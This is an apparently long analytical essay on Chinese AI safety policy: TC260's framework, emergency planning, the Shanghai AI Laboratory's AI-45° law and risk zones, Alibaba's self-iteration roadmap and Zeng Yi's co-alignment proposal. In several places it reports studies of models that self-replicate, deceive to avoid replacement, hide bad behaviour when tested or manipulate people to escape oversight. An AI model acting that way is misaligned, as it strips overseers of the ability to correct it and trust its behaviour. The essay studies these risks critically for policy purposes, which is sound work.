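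Neither AI Plus nor the Five-Year Plan describes a world with superintelligence or includes instructions for dealing with it. Both look ahead to 2035, when China should have the income per person of a moderately developed country and AI in every part of its economy. Plan A forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

### Loss of control as an emergency

The standards committee TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, have gone further than the economic planners. They published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications and those to society. It also includes a grading scheme based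 on where an AI system is used, at what scale, and how intelligent it is. The last criterion could matter for superintelligence, because the grade would presumably rise as models improved. But the Framework is guidance that developers are free to disregard.

Version 2.0 added "prevent loss of control" as a principle of governance and called for more agreement on tackling the risk together. The phrase is ambiguous, because the same document also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That warning is about people getting dangerous knowledge from a model that does exactly what they ask. Preventing this requires filters and restricted access, which would not stop an AI system pursuing its own goals. Zhang and colleagues find both dangers in the Framework.

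China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. They may be right, but the list does not prove it, because it also includes data security, and most data breaches cause no deaths. The Framework's explicit concern with weapons and loss of control is better evidence for their view.

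The Five-Year Plan, by contrast, promises monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life, but its only examples of harm are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Some of the delegates who gathered when it was published went further. According to AI Safety in China, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. He also wanted AI used more in cyber defence, his company's business. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency system for AI security involving several ministries and regular drills.

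### A dangerous finding in four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and recovery. In September 2025, TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want to add frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to specific safeguards if their models cross thresholds of dangerous capability. Most of their paper concerns the first two phases, when a disaster can still be prevented.

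China's binding 2023 rules, known as the Interim Measures, require a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, which concern content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues describe its requirements as mandatory. An earlier draft, from February 2024, told providers to pay attention to self-replication, malware and biological and chemical weapons. On Zhang and colleagues' account, no existing rule requires a company to test whether an unreleased model can copy itself onto rented servers and keep running there. They suggest that regulators should require a frontier safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks before registering a model, perhaps using tests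 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The test result belongs to the second phase, monitoring and early warning. Since October 2025 the Cybersecurity Law has included language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, and TC260 advises providers to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Existing regulations also require companies to report incidents, but a company might argue that a result in a closed test was not an incident. Under the proposal, the company would already have a threshold for self-replication, and crossing it would trigger stronger safeguards without further debate. The company would also have a direct channel to the government, and the owners of large computing clusters would watch for copies of the model that had already escaped.

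The third phase would begin if copies of the model had escaped. The paper suggests that the company should then cut off public and staff access to the model, that computing providers should deny the copies hardware, and that regulators should be told quickly. TC260's guidelines tell providers to act swiftly but are voluntary. Officials have nonetheless moved fast against a much smaller danger. In early 2026 many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and CNCERT warned that it could misread instructions and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, although that year's work report called for faster adoption of AI agents in general.

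In the recovery phase, TC260 advises providers to assess how well they responded. Zhang and colleagues add revised safety policies, regular exercises, and investigations that do not assign blame, so that staff speak honestly. None of these measures determines whether the company may ever release the model. Despite their disagreements, Plan A and the MIRI draft both require evidence that the next step is safe before it is taken. The Chinese proposal would need a similar rule to govern a transition to superintelligence.

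Even so, its basic design suits a government that is undecided about AGI. Holden Karnofsky, whose work the authors cite, calls such policies "if-then commitments" and argues that people can agree on them without agreeing that the danger is near. An official who doubts that any model will soon copy itself loses little by writing down what should happen if one does.

Making developers comply is harder. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the paper. Neither had five of the 17 other signatories. A survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first one, dropped its promise to pause development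 if its safeguards were inadequate. The paper therefore calls for legal requirements. AI Safety in China reports no sign that a comprehensive AI law is imminent and predicts more gradual changes to existing laws, so registration may be the more practical way to introduce the requirements.

Chinese regulatory habits could also work against the idea. The Five-Year Plan encourages "trigger-based regulation" for new industries. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that this means regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks emerge. In practice they often wait until the problems are highly visible. This approach helped China's internet companies grow, and it is reasonable for harms that a government can reverse. But if a model can copy itself, regulators have to act on test results, because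 it may be too late once the harm is visible.

### Jobs and unrest

A more immediate danger may come from the success of AI Plus. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the plan could fail because investment is short, local governments duplicate each other's projects, or the technology hits unexpected limits. It could also succeed so quickly that social disruption outpaces even an adaptive authoritarian state. Singer considers the second possibility more challenging.

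Singer's main example is education. The gaokao, China's university entrance exam, has long given young people from any background an imperfect chance to rise. A student who enters university at 18 may now find that AI has transformed the field by the time they graduate at 22, or at 25 after the graduate study that the Party increasingly encourages. If jobs disappear for graduates with prestigious science and engineering degrees, people who did everything expected of them will have a grievance against the system. Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a corresponding increase in disruption.

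Officials have numerical targets for how fast AI should spread but none for how fast workers can adjust, which gives them a reason to push ahead when the two conflict. His argument rests on this incentive, not on a particular forecast of job losses. He gives no estimate of how many jobs are at risk and accepts that AI might create new kinds of white-collar work. China's population is also ageing, so some automation will fill jobs that have too few workers.

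The government has acknowledged that AI could threaten jobs. In AI Plus, the State Council calls for training in AI skills, investment in areas likely to create jobs, and assessments of the risk to employment. It promotes AI agents for dangerous work and for jobs with too few workers, but also calls for their wide use in fields such as software, finance and law. The Five-Year Plan adds retraining, support for keeping people in work, and monitoring of AI's effects on the labour market. It also aims to raise wages in line with productivity and keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent, though the unemployment target, like the AI targets, is not binding. Early in 2026 the government announced that it was preparing a separate policy on AI and employment.

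These are sensible policies for an economy in which most people still work for a living. The State Council wants everyone to share in the benefits of AI, and the Five-Year Plan would distribute much of them through wages, social insurance and public services. China's domestic plans therefore contain more on distribution than most of the English-language plans do. But if AI did nearly all the work, as it does in Plan A by the late 2030s, wages could no longer spread the gains, and neither Chinese document includes anything like Plan A's dividend to replace them.

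## Roadmaps from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Alibaba

Unlike China's planners, two Chinese developers have published paths to far more advanced AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, released a roadmap to safe AGI in December 2024 and has since tested leading models for dangerous abilities. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba, described a path to "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) and confirmed a plan to spend US$52 billion on AI infrastructure. The laboratory says far more about safety than Wu does, and far less about capability.

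### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticize developers for building a model first and looking for its faults afterwards. Red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model, exposes particular weaknesses but cannot cover every threat, and people can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Yang and colleagues call the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that have become powerful faster than they have become safe.

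Yang and colleagues present their remedy as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Ideally, a developer improves both at the same rate, following a 45-degree line. They accept some deviation within a defined range but do not say what that range is.

They place "red lines" below the line and to its right, where a system is far more capable than it is safe, to mark dangers that could be irreversible and catastrophic. They take five examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. A "yellow line" is an earlier warning threshold. Models below it need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safety procedures.

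Despite its name, the AI-45° Law is a rule for developers to follow, not a description of how AI develops. Yang and colleagues believe that AI safety lags far behind capabilities.

### What "in step" could mean

An angle on a graph depends on the units of its axes, and Yang and colleagues give no units. Suppose a developer scores capability and safety out of 100, and both scores rise by ten points in a year, so the line on the graph rises at 45 degrees. If a regulator scores safety out of 200 instead, the same progress counts as 20 points and the line rises at about 63 degrees. The developer now seems to be putting safety ahead of capability, although the model is the same.

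Percentage changes would avoid this problem, because a doubling means the same thing on either scale. But many measures of safety have a ceiling. A model that refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests cannot double that rate.

Counting failures may work better. The American research organisation METR measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), written by the laboratory's own testers, cites METR's estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. If an agent makes dangerous mistakes at a steady rate per hour's worth of work, it makes twice as many per task when its tasks become twice as long. The hourly rate would have to halve to keep the number per task the same.

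"In step" could then mean keeping the expected number of dangerous mistakes per task constant. With a doubling every seven months, developers would have to cut the hourly rate of such mistakes by a factor of about 3.3 each year (2 to the power of 12/7). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would require a seventeenfold cut each year. Even this standard would be too lenient if stronger agents did more damage with each mistake.

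If safety is already far behind capability, improving both at the same rate preserves the gap. To get back to the line, developers would have to improve safety faster than capability for a time. Yang and colleagues do not ask anyone to slow capability development, but their rule implies that developers must do so whenever safety research cannot catch up, which makes the proposal more radical than their talk of "balance" suggests.

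The coloured lines are also ambiguous. On the graph, a developer could move a model away from the red lines by making it safer. But Yang and colleagues also define the yellow line as the point where a system's capabilities approach a dangerous level, and better safeguards would not change those capabilities. A company with a strong, well-guarded model could therefore cite the graph to argue that it needs only basic testing, even though it would need the stricter procedures under the definition.

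### Three layers and five levels

To put the rule into practice, Yang and colleagues sort safety techniques into three layers. They model these on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation," whose three steps are noticing patterns, predicting the effects of an intervention, and imagining what would have happened otherwise.

In the first, the Approximate Alignment Layer, a model learns human values as patterns in data. Developers train it on examples of good answers and try to remove the influence of bad data, such as private information. In the second, the Intervenable Layer, people or other AIs rate the model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers also alter the model's internal features to see how its behaviour changes. This layer is meant to let operators trace each step of the model's reasoning and correct it in real time. In the third, the Reflectable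 Layer, the system examines its own decisions, considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently and refines its understanding of human values. Several models would also check each other's reasoning.

With first-layer training, a system that orders medicines for a hospital learns from examples that the hospital should never run out of insulin. With second-layer methods, a pharmacist can see why the system reduced an order and overrule it. A third-layer system would work out for itself how the smaller order would affect patients, and change its plan.

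Most of the methods in the first two layers were already common in 2024, but much of the third was a research goal. The third layer gives the system more responsibility for judging itself. Yang and colleagues hope that AI systems can determine "which values are important and worth pursuing". But if a system starts with the wrong values, it may use them to judge its own reflections and become more confident in its mistakes. External checks could catch this, but Yang and colleagues describe them only briefly, under the heading "exogenous trustworthiness".

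Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness. At the first, perception, a system takes in information reliably. At the second, reasoning, people can follow and verify its steps. The third, decision-making, mainly concerns robots and other systems in the physical world, which must act in time and explain their decisions. At the fourth, autonomy, a system improves and restrains itself without drifting from its goals. At the fifth, collaboration, people and many AIs settle conflicts over values. They placed most 2024 models at the first level but put OpenAI's o1-preview at the second, because it reviewed policies and checked safety as it reasoned.

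These levels could define "in step" without units of measurement if developers had to show that a system was trustworthy at one level before giving it the abilities of the next. Yang and colleagues do not propose this rule, and they provide no test for passing a level. Developers and users have gone ahead without such a test. The OpenClaw agent, already widely used in China, acts on its users' behalf and so belongs with the autonomous systems of level four.

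### Green, yellow and red zones

In 2025 the laboratory published a more practical document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with the consultancy Concordia AI. It turns the coloured lines into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

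The framework's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups the dangers into misuse by malicious people, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when institutions cannot keep up with AI. The laboratory tests for seven specific risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research outside human control
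- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents, for example to commit fraud

These seven tests cover less than the four groups. AI45Lab defines loss of control to include a gradual reduction in human oversight as well as AIs actively undermining it, but none of the tests measures the gradual reduction. A country that spreads AI as widely as China plans to under AI Plus is particularly exposed to this risk. Even if every model had passed all seven tests, officials could stop checking an AI's decisions because there were too many to check.

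The zones avoid the problem of the missing units because each risk has its own tests and thresholds, so nobody has to compare skill at hacking with honesty. But they cannot show whether safety as a whole has kept up with capability. A model might be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion, and the 45-degree line gives no way to combine the two ratings.

Chen, Lu and colleagues reported the laboratory's first results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). All the recent frontier models they tested were in the green or yellow zones. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, crossed it for self-replication or deception.

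### The 2026 test results

For version 1.5, dated February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models. Eight came from Chinese companies: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. The other five included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A Chinese institute can therefore test American models through ordinary access, without a treaty, but only models the companies have released. A plan for superintelligence would need inspectors to test models before release as well.

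In hacking exercises, the models solved easy and moderately difficult problems quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). They often succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. Models with better general reasoning were also better at hacking, so making a model more useful may also make it more dangerous.

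The limits that Liu and colleagues found are already out of date. Their evaluation ended on 31 January 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Testing once a year, or even twice, may be too slow for zones that are meant to give early warning.

The report also describes attempts to reduce the risks, with mixed results. One training method reduced how far models shifted their opinions under persuasion by up to 62 per cent, without harming their general abilities. On the laboratory's graph, that would be a move straight up, towards more safety at the same capability. But the method makes AIs harder to persuade and doesn't protect people from newer reasoning models, which were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations.

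Honesty was harder to restore. Training data with only 1 to 5 per cent flawed examples made models dishonest on unrelated subjects, and reducing the share of flawed examples helped only a little.

For uncontrolled AI research, Liu and colleagues focused on what they call "mis-evolution". An agent that stores memories of its past work may learn unsafe shortcuts from them, and an agent that builds its own tools may reuse a harmful one. Safety reminders and instructions in the prompt gave only superficial protection. Agents that talked to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. These tests concern changes to the memories and tools around a model. English-language plans focus more on the risk of AIs designing their successors, which would be a much larger change.

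Open-weights models expose another weakness in the zones. If a new test puts an open model in the red zone, its developer can stop work on the next version but cannot suspend copies that people have already downloaded. Seven of the 13 models were open, and Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that open models handled about a third of the text processed in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Concordia and staff of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) have written a separate framework, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is a sign that Chinese developers recognise the issue.

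Of the seven elements, the laboratory's work is strongest on the technical route to safety, because it classifies methods and provides a growing set of tests. It partly covers ordered steps and verification. The zones link findings to safeguards, but the 2024 roadmap has no rule for moving from one level of trustworthiness to the next, and the laboratory cannot make a company stop. On who builds and decides, Yang and colleagues say only that governance should balance the interests of governments, companies, academics and civil society. They think AI may soon surpass human intelligence but give no date. Their end state is trustworthy AGI, but they do not describe the society around it or how people would share the benefits.

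### Alibaba's three stages

Wu gave his speech on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. According to ChinaTalk (2025), an American newsletter about China, the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. DeepSeek's head had already talked about creating AGI, but Wu called AGI a beginning and ASI the next destination.

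In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu describes three stages. The first is the "emergence of intelligence", in which models learn from the text people have put online. In the second, "autonomous action", they use tools and write software to complete tasks, while people set the goals. Wu places the industry in this stage. The third is "self-iteration", when AI surpasses people.

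Wu thinks the third stage requires two things. The first is that AI has direct access to raw data from the physical world, because people's summaries contain only what people have noticed. He gives the example of a carmaker planning next year's model. An AI with only customer surveys has little more information than the managers, but one with all the data from the cars might design a better car than any team of people could.

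The second requirement is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own designs. They would also keep learning in use, with each interaction slightly adjusting their parameters. Wu expects an early form of ASI to emerge after many such cycles. He says that once AI crosses what he calls the "singularity", technology would advance faster than anyone can imagine, and he mentions medicine, new materials, clean energy, the climate and interstellar travel.

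The feedback loop resembles the intelligence explosion that worries Scher and colleagues, but Wu presents it as good news. China's standards committee TC260, in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats the same tendency as a reason for vigilance.

Wu also connects superintelligence to the state's policy of diffusion, arguing that as AI spreads through factories, logistics and offices, it gains access to the data it needs to improve itself. If Wu is right, a government could bring superintelligence closer by pursuing diffusion for ordinary economic reasons. His claim is uncertain because systems that improve mainly by writing code and running experiments on computers might need little data from factories. But the claim still weakens the idea that China has chosen diffusion instead of superintelligence.

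Wu repeated the three stages that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), he now called the second stage AGI and described AGI as already here. Six weeks earlier, he had treated better coding as a necessary step toward AGI. He was probably using the term loosely for agents that can act on their own. Any step in a transition plan that depended on the arrival of AGI would need a definition that a company could not change between speeches.

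### The money and the models

Alibaba has pledged 380 billion yuan over three years for AI infrastructure, with more to follow, as TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) also reports. That is about US$17 billion a year, or roughly 4 per cent of the US$400 billion that Wu said the world had invested in AI over the previous year. Wu gives no timetable for ASI. The closest he comes is a forecast that Alibaba's data centres will use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which works out at growth of about 26 per cent a year.

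Wu wants Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, to become the "Android" of AI. By his count, the company had released more than 300 open models, which users had downloaded over 600 million times and made into more than 170,000 variants. He also predicts that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide will be large enough to meet the demand for AI. Anyone could have the models, but a handful of companies, presumably including Alibaba, would own the machines that run them at scale. This strategy makes sense for a company that rents out computers. It also addresses concentrated power differently than Plan A does with its audited data centres.

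Alibaba's openness may not extend to its strongest models. The Geopolitechs account describes Qwen3-Max, launched the same day, as Alibaba's most powerful "open-source" model, but Liu and colleagues list it as proprietary. If they are right, Alibaba was already keeping its most powerful model proprietary while promoting open source.

### What Wu leaves out

Wu asked how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own. He said Alibaba was optimistic, then talked about productivity. Ten hours of work might produce ten or a hundred times as much as before, and each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs (the processors that run AI) working for them. He did not discuss safety measures or who would decide whether to begin the third stage. People set the goals in his second stage, but he did not explain who would set them once the systems were redesigning themselves.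 His roadmap contains no point at which anyone would check whether it was safe to go on, though Alibaba may have a safety policy that he did not cover in a keynote for developers and customers.

Self-iteration would also undermine China's existing checks. Registration and security assessment come before release, and the laboratory likewise tests particular versions of models. Both rely on the model changing little after it passes. If every interaction adjusted the parameters, the results would start to go out of date as soon as people used the model. Liu and colleagues found that even changes in an agent's memory and tools could make it less safe, and that simple instructions did little to prevent this. Wu's systems would need continuous testing and someone with the authority to stop them from learning.

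Wu's speech covers only parts of four of the seven elements. He describes an end state in which people work with vast numbers of agents and robots, and he puts his stages in order, but he does not say what finding would permit moving from one to the next. He names the likely builders, the owners of five or six cloud platforms, but no one to authorise or restrain them. On distribution, he envisages 100 GPUs per person, which would mean 140 billion for China's population alone, but he does not explain who would pay for them or who would go without at first. He gives no date for ASI, no technical route to safety and no means of verification. On the laboratory's graph, he describes movement only along the capability axis, and he wants it to be fast, whereas Zeng Yi, a researcher in Beijing, has proposed slowing superintelligence down.

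## Zeng Yi's proposal: slow superintelligence down and prepare to live with it

Zeng Yi believes that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, but that people should still prepare to share a society with it. He is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Yenching Academy's notice of his November 2025 lecture at Peking University. He also helps lead China's AI safety institute. These posts put him close to official policy, but he goes beyond it. He asks developers to slow down, which Xi did not, and he expects superintelligent machines to claim rights, whereas Xi wants AI to remain a trusted tool.

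### The case for going slowly

Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI quotes the briefing, in which he added that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that doing so might take decades. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that scientists still had neither the evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

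Zeng explained his position in February 2026 to Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains English excerpts from the interview, under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The conversation began with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had published in October 2025. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities backed it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it was reliably safe and controllable and had public support. Zeng defended the concern behind the letter. According to MIRI, he had signed two others in 2023, one for a pause in giant AI experiments and one on the risk of extinction.

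Peng asked why superintelligence should differ from earlier technologies, which people had eventually learned to govern. Zeng answered that superintelligence would be close to a living being, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people could not follow, whereas AGI, as people now use the term, is a tool for processing information. This definition is more demanding than the usual one, which concerns only ability. But his main argument does not depend on superintelligence being conscious. If a very capable system's goals differ slightly from human values, its capability could turn that small difference into a catastrophe.

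In the Chinese version of the interview, Zeng also cites studies in which current models used deception to avoid replacement and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. The second finding is a particular problem for the government's registration system and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones, because both rely on tests.

Zeng thinks developers can handle familiar problems, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, by repeatedly attacking, repairing and retesting a model. For superintelligence, he wants developers to build in safety from the start and not lower safeguards to protect a model's performance. He assigns the greatest responsibility to the countries with the most advanced AI. He says one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would require cooperation.

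Zeng's request to "slow down a bit" is much vaguer than his diagnosis. If finding a reason for superintelligence to protect people may take decades, a slight delay will not be enough. He doesn't propose a limit on training runs, say what finding would allow work to resume, or explain where AGI should stop. If AGI can do the work of AI researchers, as many English-language writers expect, a slowdown that waits for the first signs of superintelligence could start too late.

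Zeng's caution is not the general view in Beijing either. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development should come first, according to a Russian report citing TASS. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. That exception could cover the superintelligence Zeng fears, so the two may disagree mainly about how near the danger is.

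### External oversight

Zeng's plan for living with superintelligence starts from the weaknesses of current alignment methods. Training on human ratings would break down because people cannot reliably rate the work of a system that understands far more than they do. Researchers have tried using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4 with supervision from a much weaker GPT-2-level model and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, doubt that this would work for superintelligence, because a stronger model might deceive its supervisor or see no reason to keep learning from it.

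Zeng and his colleagues propose both overseeing AI better and building AI that cares about people for its own reasons. They call this "super co-alignment" because people would adapt their values too.

Oversight would work as a cycle. Suppose an AI allocates a city's public housing. Automated tests would compare its decisions with many human values and might show that it ranks elderly applicants too low. Interpretability tools would then look for the cause, perhaps a learned preference for tenants who will stay for decades. People would correct that preference and improve the signals they use to supervise the system. The tests would continue as the AI became more capable and as society's ideas about fairness changed.

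People would keep the final decision, and some red lines, such as human safety, could never be crossed. Zeng and colleagues also want different levels of safeguards for different stages of AI development. But their cycle depends on tools that can find an AI's values inside the model, even when the AI tries to hide them. Researchers have no reliable tools of this kind for today's models.

### Intrinsic alignment

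Oversight can correct only the faults in the housing system that someone detects. Zeng and colleagues propose what they call intrinsic alignment so that the AI would understand for itself what losing a home would mean to an applicant, including in cases that no rule covers.

They explain the idea through the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. Before training, an AI contains neither good nor evil, and human data gives it both. Zeng and colleagues argue that human feedback, which is supposed to teach the AI the difference, cannot do so, because knowing good from evil requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. Drawing on Descartes, they say that "I think, therefore I am" is a valid inference but "you think, therefore you are" is not.

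The AI would therefore develop in stages. It would first acquire a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, remembering its experiences, knowing its abilities and recognising how its actions affect others. It would then learn theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Next it would develop affective empathy, so that others' distress mattered to it as its own did. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to emerge from these abilities, followed by moral reasoning and unselfish behaviour.

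They model their approach on the evolution of morality in mammals, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They compare training an AI to raising a child and want to start the training while people can still control the system. An AI that learned empathy while weak might keep it after becoming stronger than its teachers.

Zeng and colleagues report no new experiments. They cite two earlier studies by members of the group, in which AI agents with mechanisms for empathy, theory of mind and imagining themselves in another's place put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted. They call these studies initial demonstrations and don't say how many agents or trials were involved. Even a large trial would not answer the main question, which is whether an agent that gives up a reward in a designed dilemma would also give up power over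 people who could no longer stop it.

### Would an empathetic AI be safer?

Whether empathy makes an AI safer depends on the kind of empathy. A swindler may read people's feelings well without caring about them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research showing that language models can already create false beliefs in other agents. Theory of mind alone could therefore make an AI more dangerous. The extra safety has to come from affective empathy. But an AI that only understood people could imitate concern for them, and the paper offers no test to distinguish real concern from imitation.

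The comparison with mammals is only partly reassuring. People often care most about their own group and treat outsiders badly, and a superintelligence might count other AIs as its group. Zeng and colleagues want it to extend empathy to weaker AIs and humans alike, but evolution does not show that it would. The desire for social approval, which they also take from mammals, could teach an AI to flatter people, a fault they already see in language models.

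A sense of self could also make an AI care more about surviving, and Zeng worries about models that deceive people to avoid replacement. He and his colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They hope that empathy would restrain self-interest, but they need the sense of self to develop first. Developers would have to rely on external oversight alone until empathy developed.

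Research on current models suggests that the two halves of the plan might also interfere with each other. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that language models attributed more mind to themselves and to other things after researchers suppressed the effects of safety training. Adjusting an internal pattern associated with consciousness had similar and stronger effects. Current safety training thus discourages models from describing themselves as having minds, while Zeng's method would encourage a sense of self.

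Theory-of-mind accuracy did not change in either case. This is mild evidence against the order of development in Zeng's plan, since the models' skill at understanding others did not depend on what they claimed about themselves. But the experiments test the idea only indirectly, because a model that says it is conscious may have no self-awareness, and Zeng and colleagues do not think that current AIs have a real self.

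### Who changes whose values?

Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence should keep conventional human values. In their "sustainable symbiotic society", humans might no longer be alone at the top of the hierarchy of intelligence, and humans and superintelligence would both revise the rules for living together. The Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa also studies this kind of symbiosis.

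Zeng and colleagues list duties for both people and AIs. People should respect life, show empathy, protect AIs' privacy, avoid discrimination, take responsibility for what they create and adapt their laws. AIs should be altruistic, ensure safety, respect privacy and accept constraints. Both should respect each other's values and autonomy, cooperate and build trust. The list is a first draft, which later generations of people and AIs would revise together. Less capable AIs would not take part, because Zeng and colleagues think only AGI or superintelligence could help design the values.

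They do not say who would approve a change in this final stage, and they specify no voting rule or human veto. They recognise that values differ between cultures, but do not explain how a disagreement between, say, Indian and Chinese citizens would affect what an AI was allowed to do. Their rule that people make the ultimate decision applies to external oversight, and it is unclear how people would keep that power when AIs also write the rules.

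Persuasion makes this gap more serious. Suppose the housing AI and the public disagree about who should get homes, and ten years later they agree. The AI may have learned from the public, the public may have learned from the AI, or the AI may have manipulated the public. A test that measures only the distance between human and AI values would give the same good result in all three cases. Zeng and colleagues warn that an AI could manipulate people to escape oversight, but they do not explain how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate change.

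Their best protection against this is red lines, which would keep some values from being revised. But they also want AIs to reconstruct safety boundaries through their own reasoning, so a workable version of the plan would have to specify which boundaries an AI may redraw and which only people may change.

### If empathy fails

If an AI never developed real empathy, external oversight would have to contain it through mandatory limits, red lines and continual correction. Zeng and colleagues say oversight is also necessary when the AI does care, because its own idea of justice may not match what people want in a moral dilemma. Oversight is a reasonable backup for systems that people can still supervise, but a weak one for superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues propose intrinsic alignment precisely because a superintelligence may evade human oversight, so if intrinsic alignment failed, oversight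 may fail too.

They acknowledge that harmony is not guaranteed, and that failure by either people or AIs would make the whole arrangement fail. They propose establishing both kinds of alignment early, while AI remains controllable. This gives Zeng's call for delay a more specific purpose than general caution, since each year before superintelligence gives people more time to correct a failed attempt. But his plan would also need a test of whether the attempt had succeeded, and a rule that stopped developers from continuing unless it had.

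### The World Internet Conference report

Co-alignment describes an end state and outlines a technical route to safety, but offers almost nothing on how governments would enforce a slowdown. Zeng addressed that subject in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025). He led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from institutions including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese research institutions and the conference organisation.

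The group recommends a global platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and have some power to oversee how they are implemented. International conventions could gradually make its rules binding. The group borrows from existing systems, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, the UN climate panel's scientific assessments and the World Health Organization's emergency procedures.

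For the most serious dangers, they propose four measures:

- agreement on preventing AI from escaping human control
- international monitoring and joint testing of frontier models
- shared rules for critical resources such as computing power, data and open-source algorithms
- emergency powers to suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments and restrict the flow of money and technology

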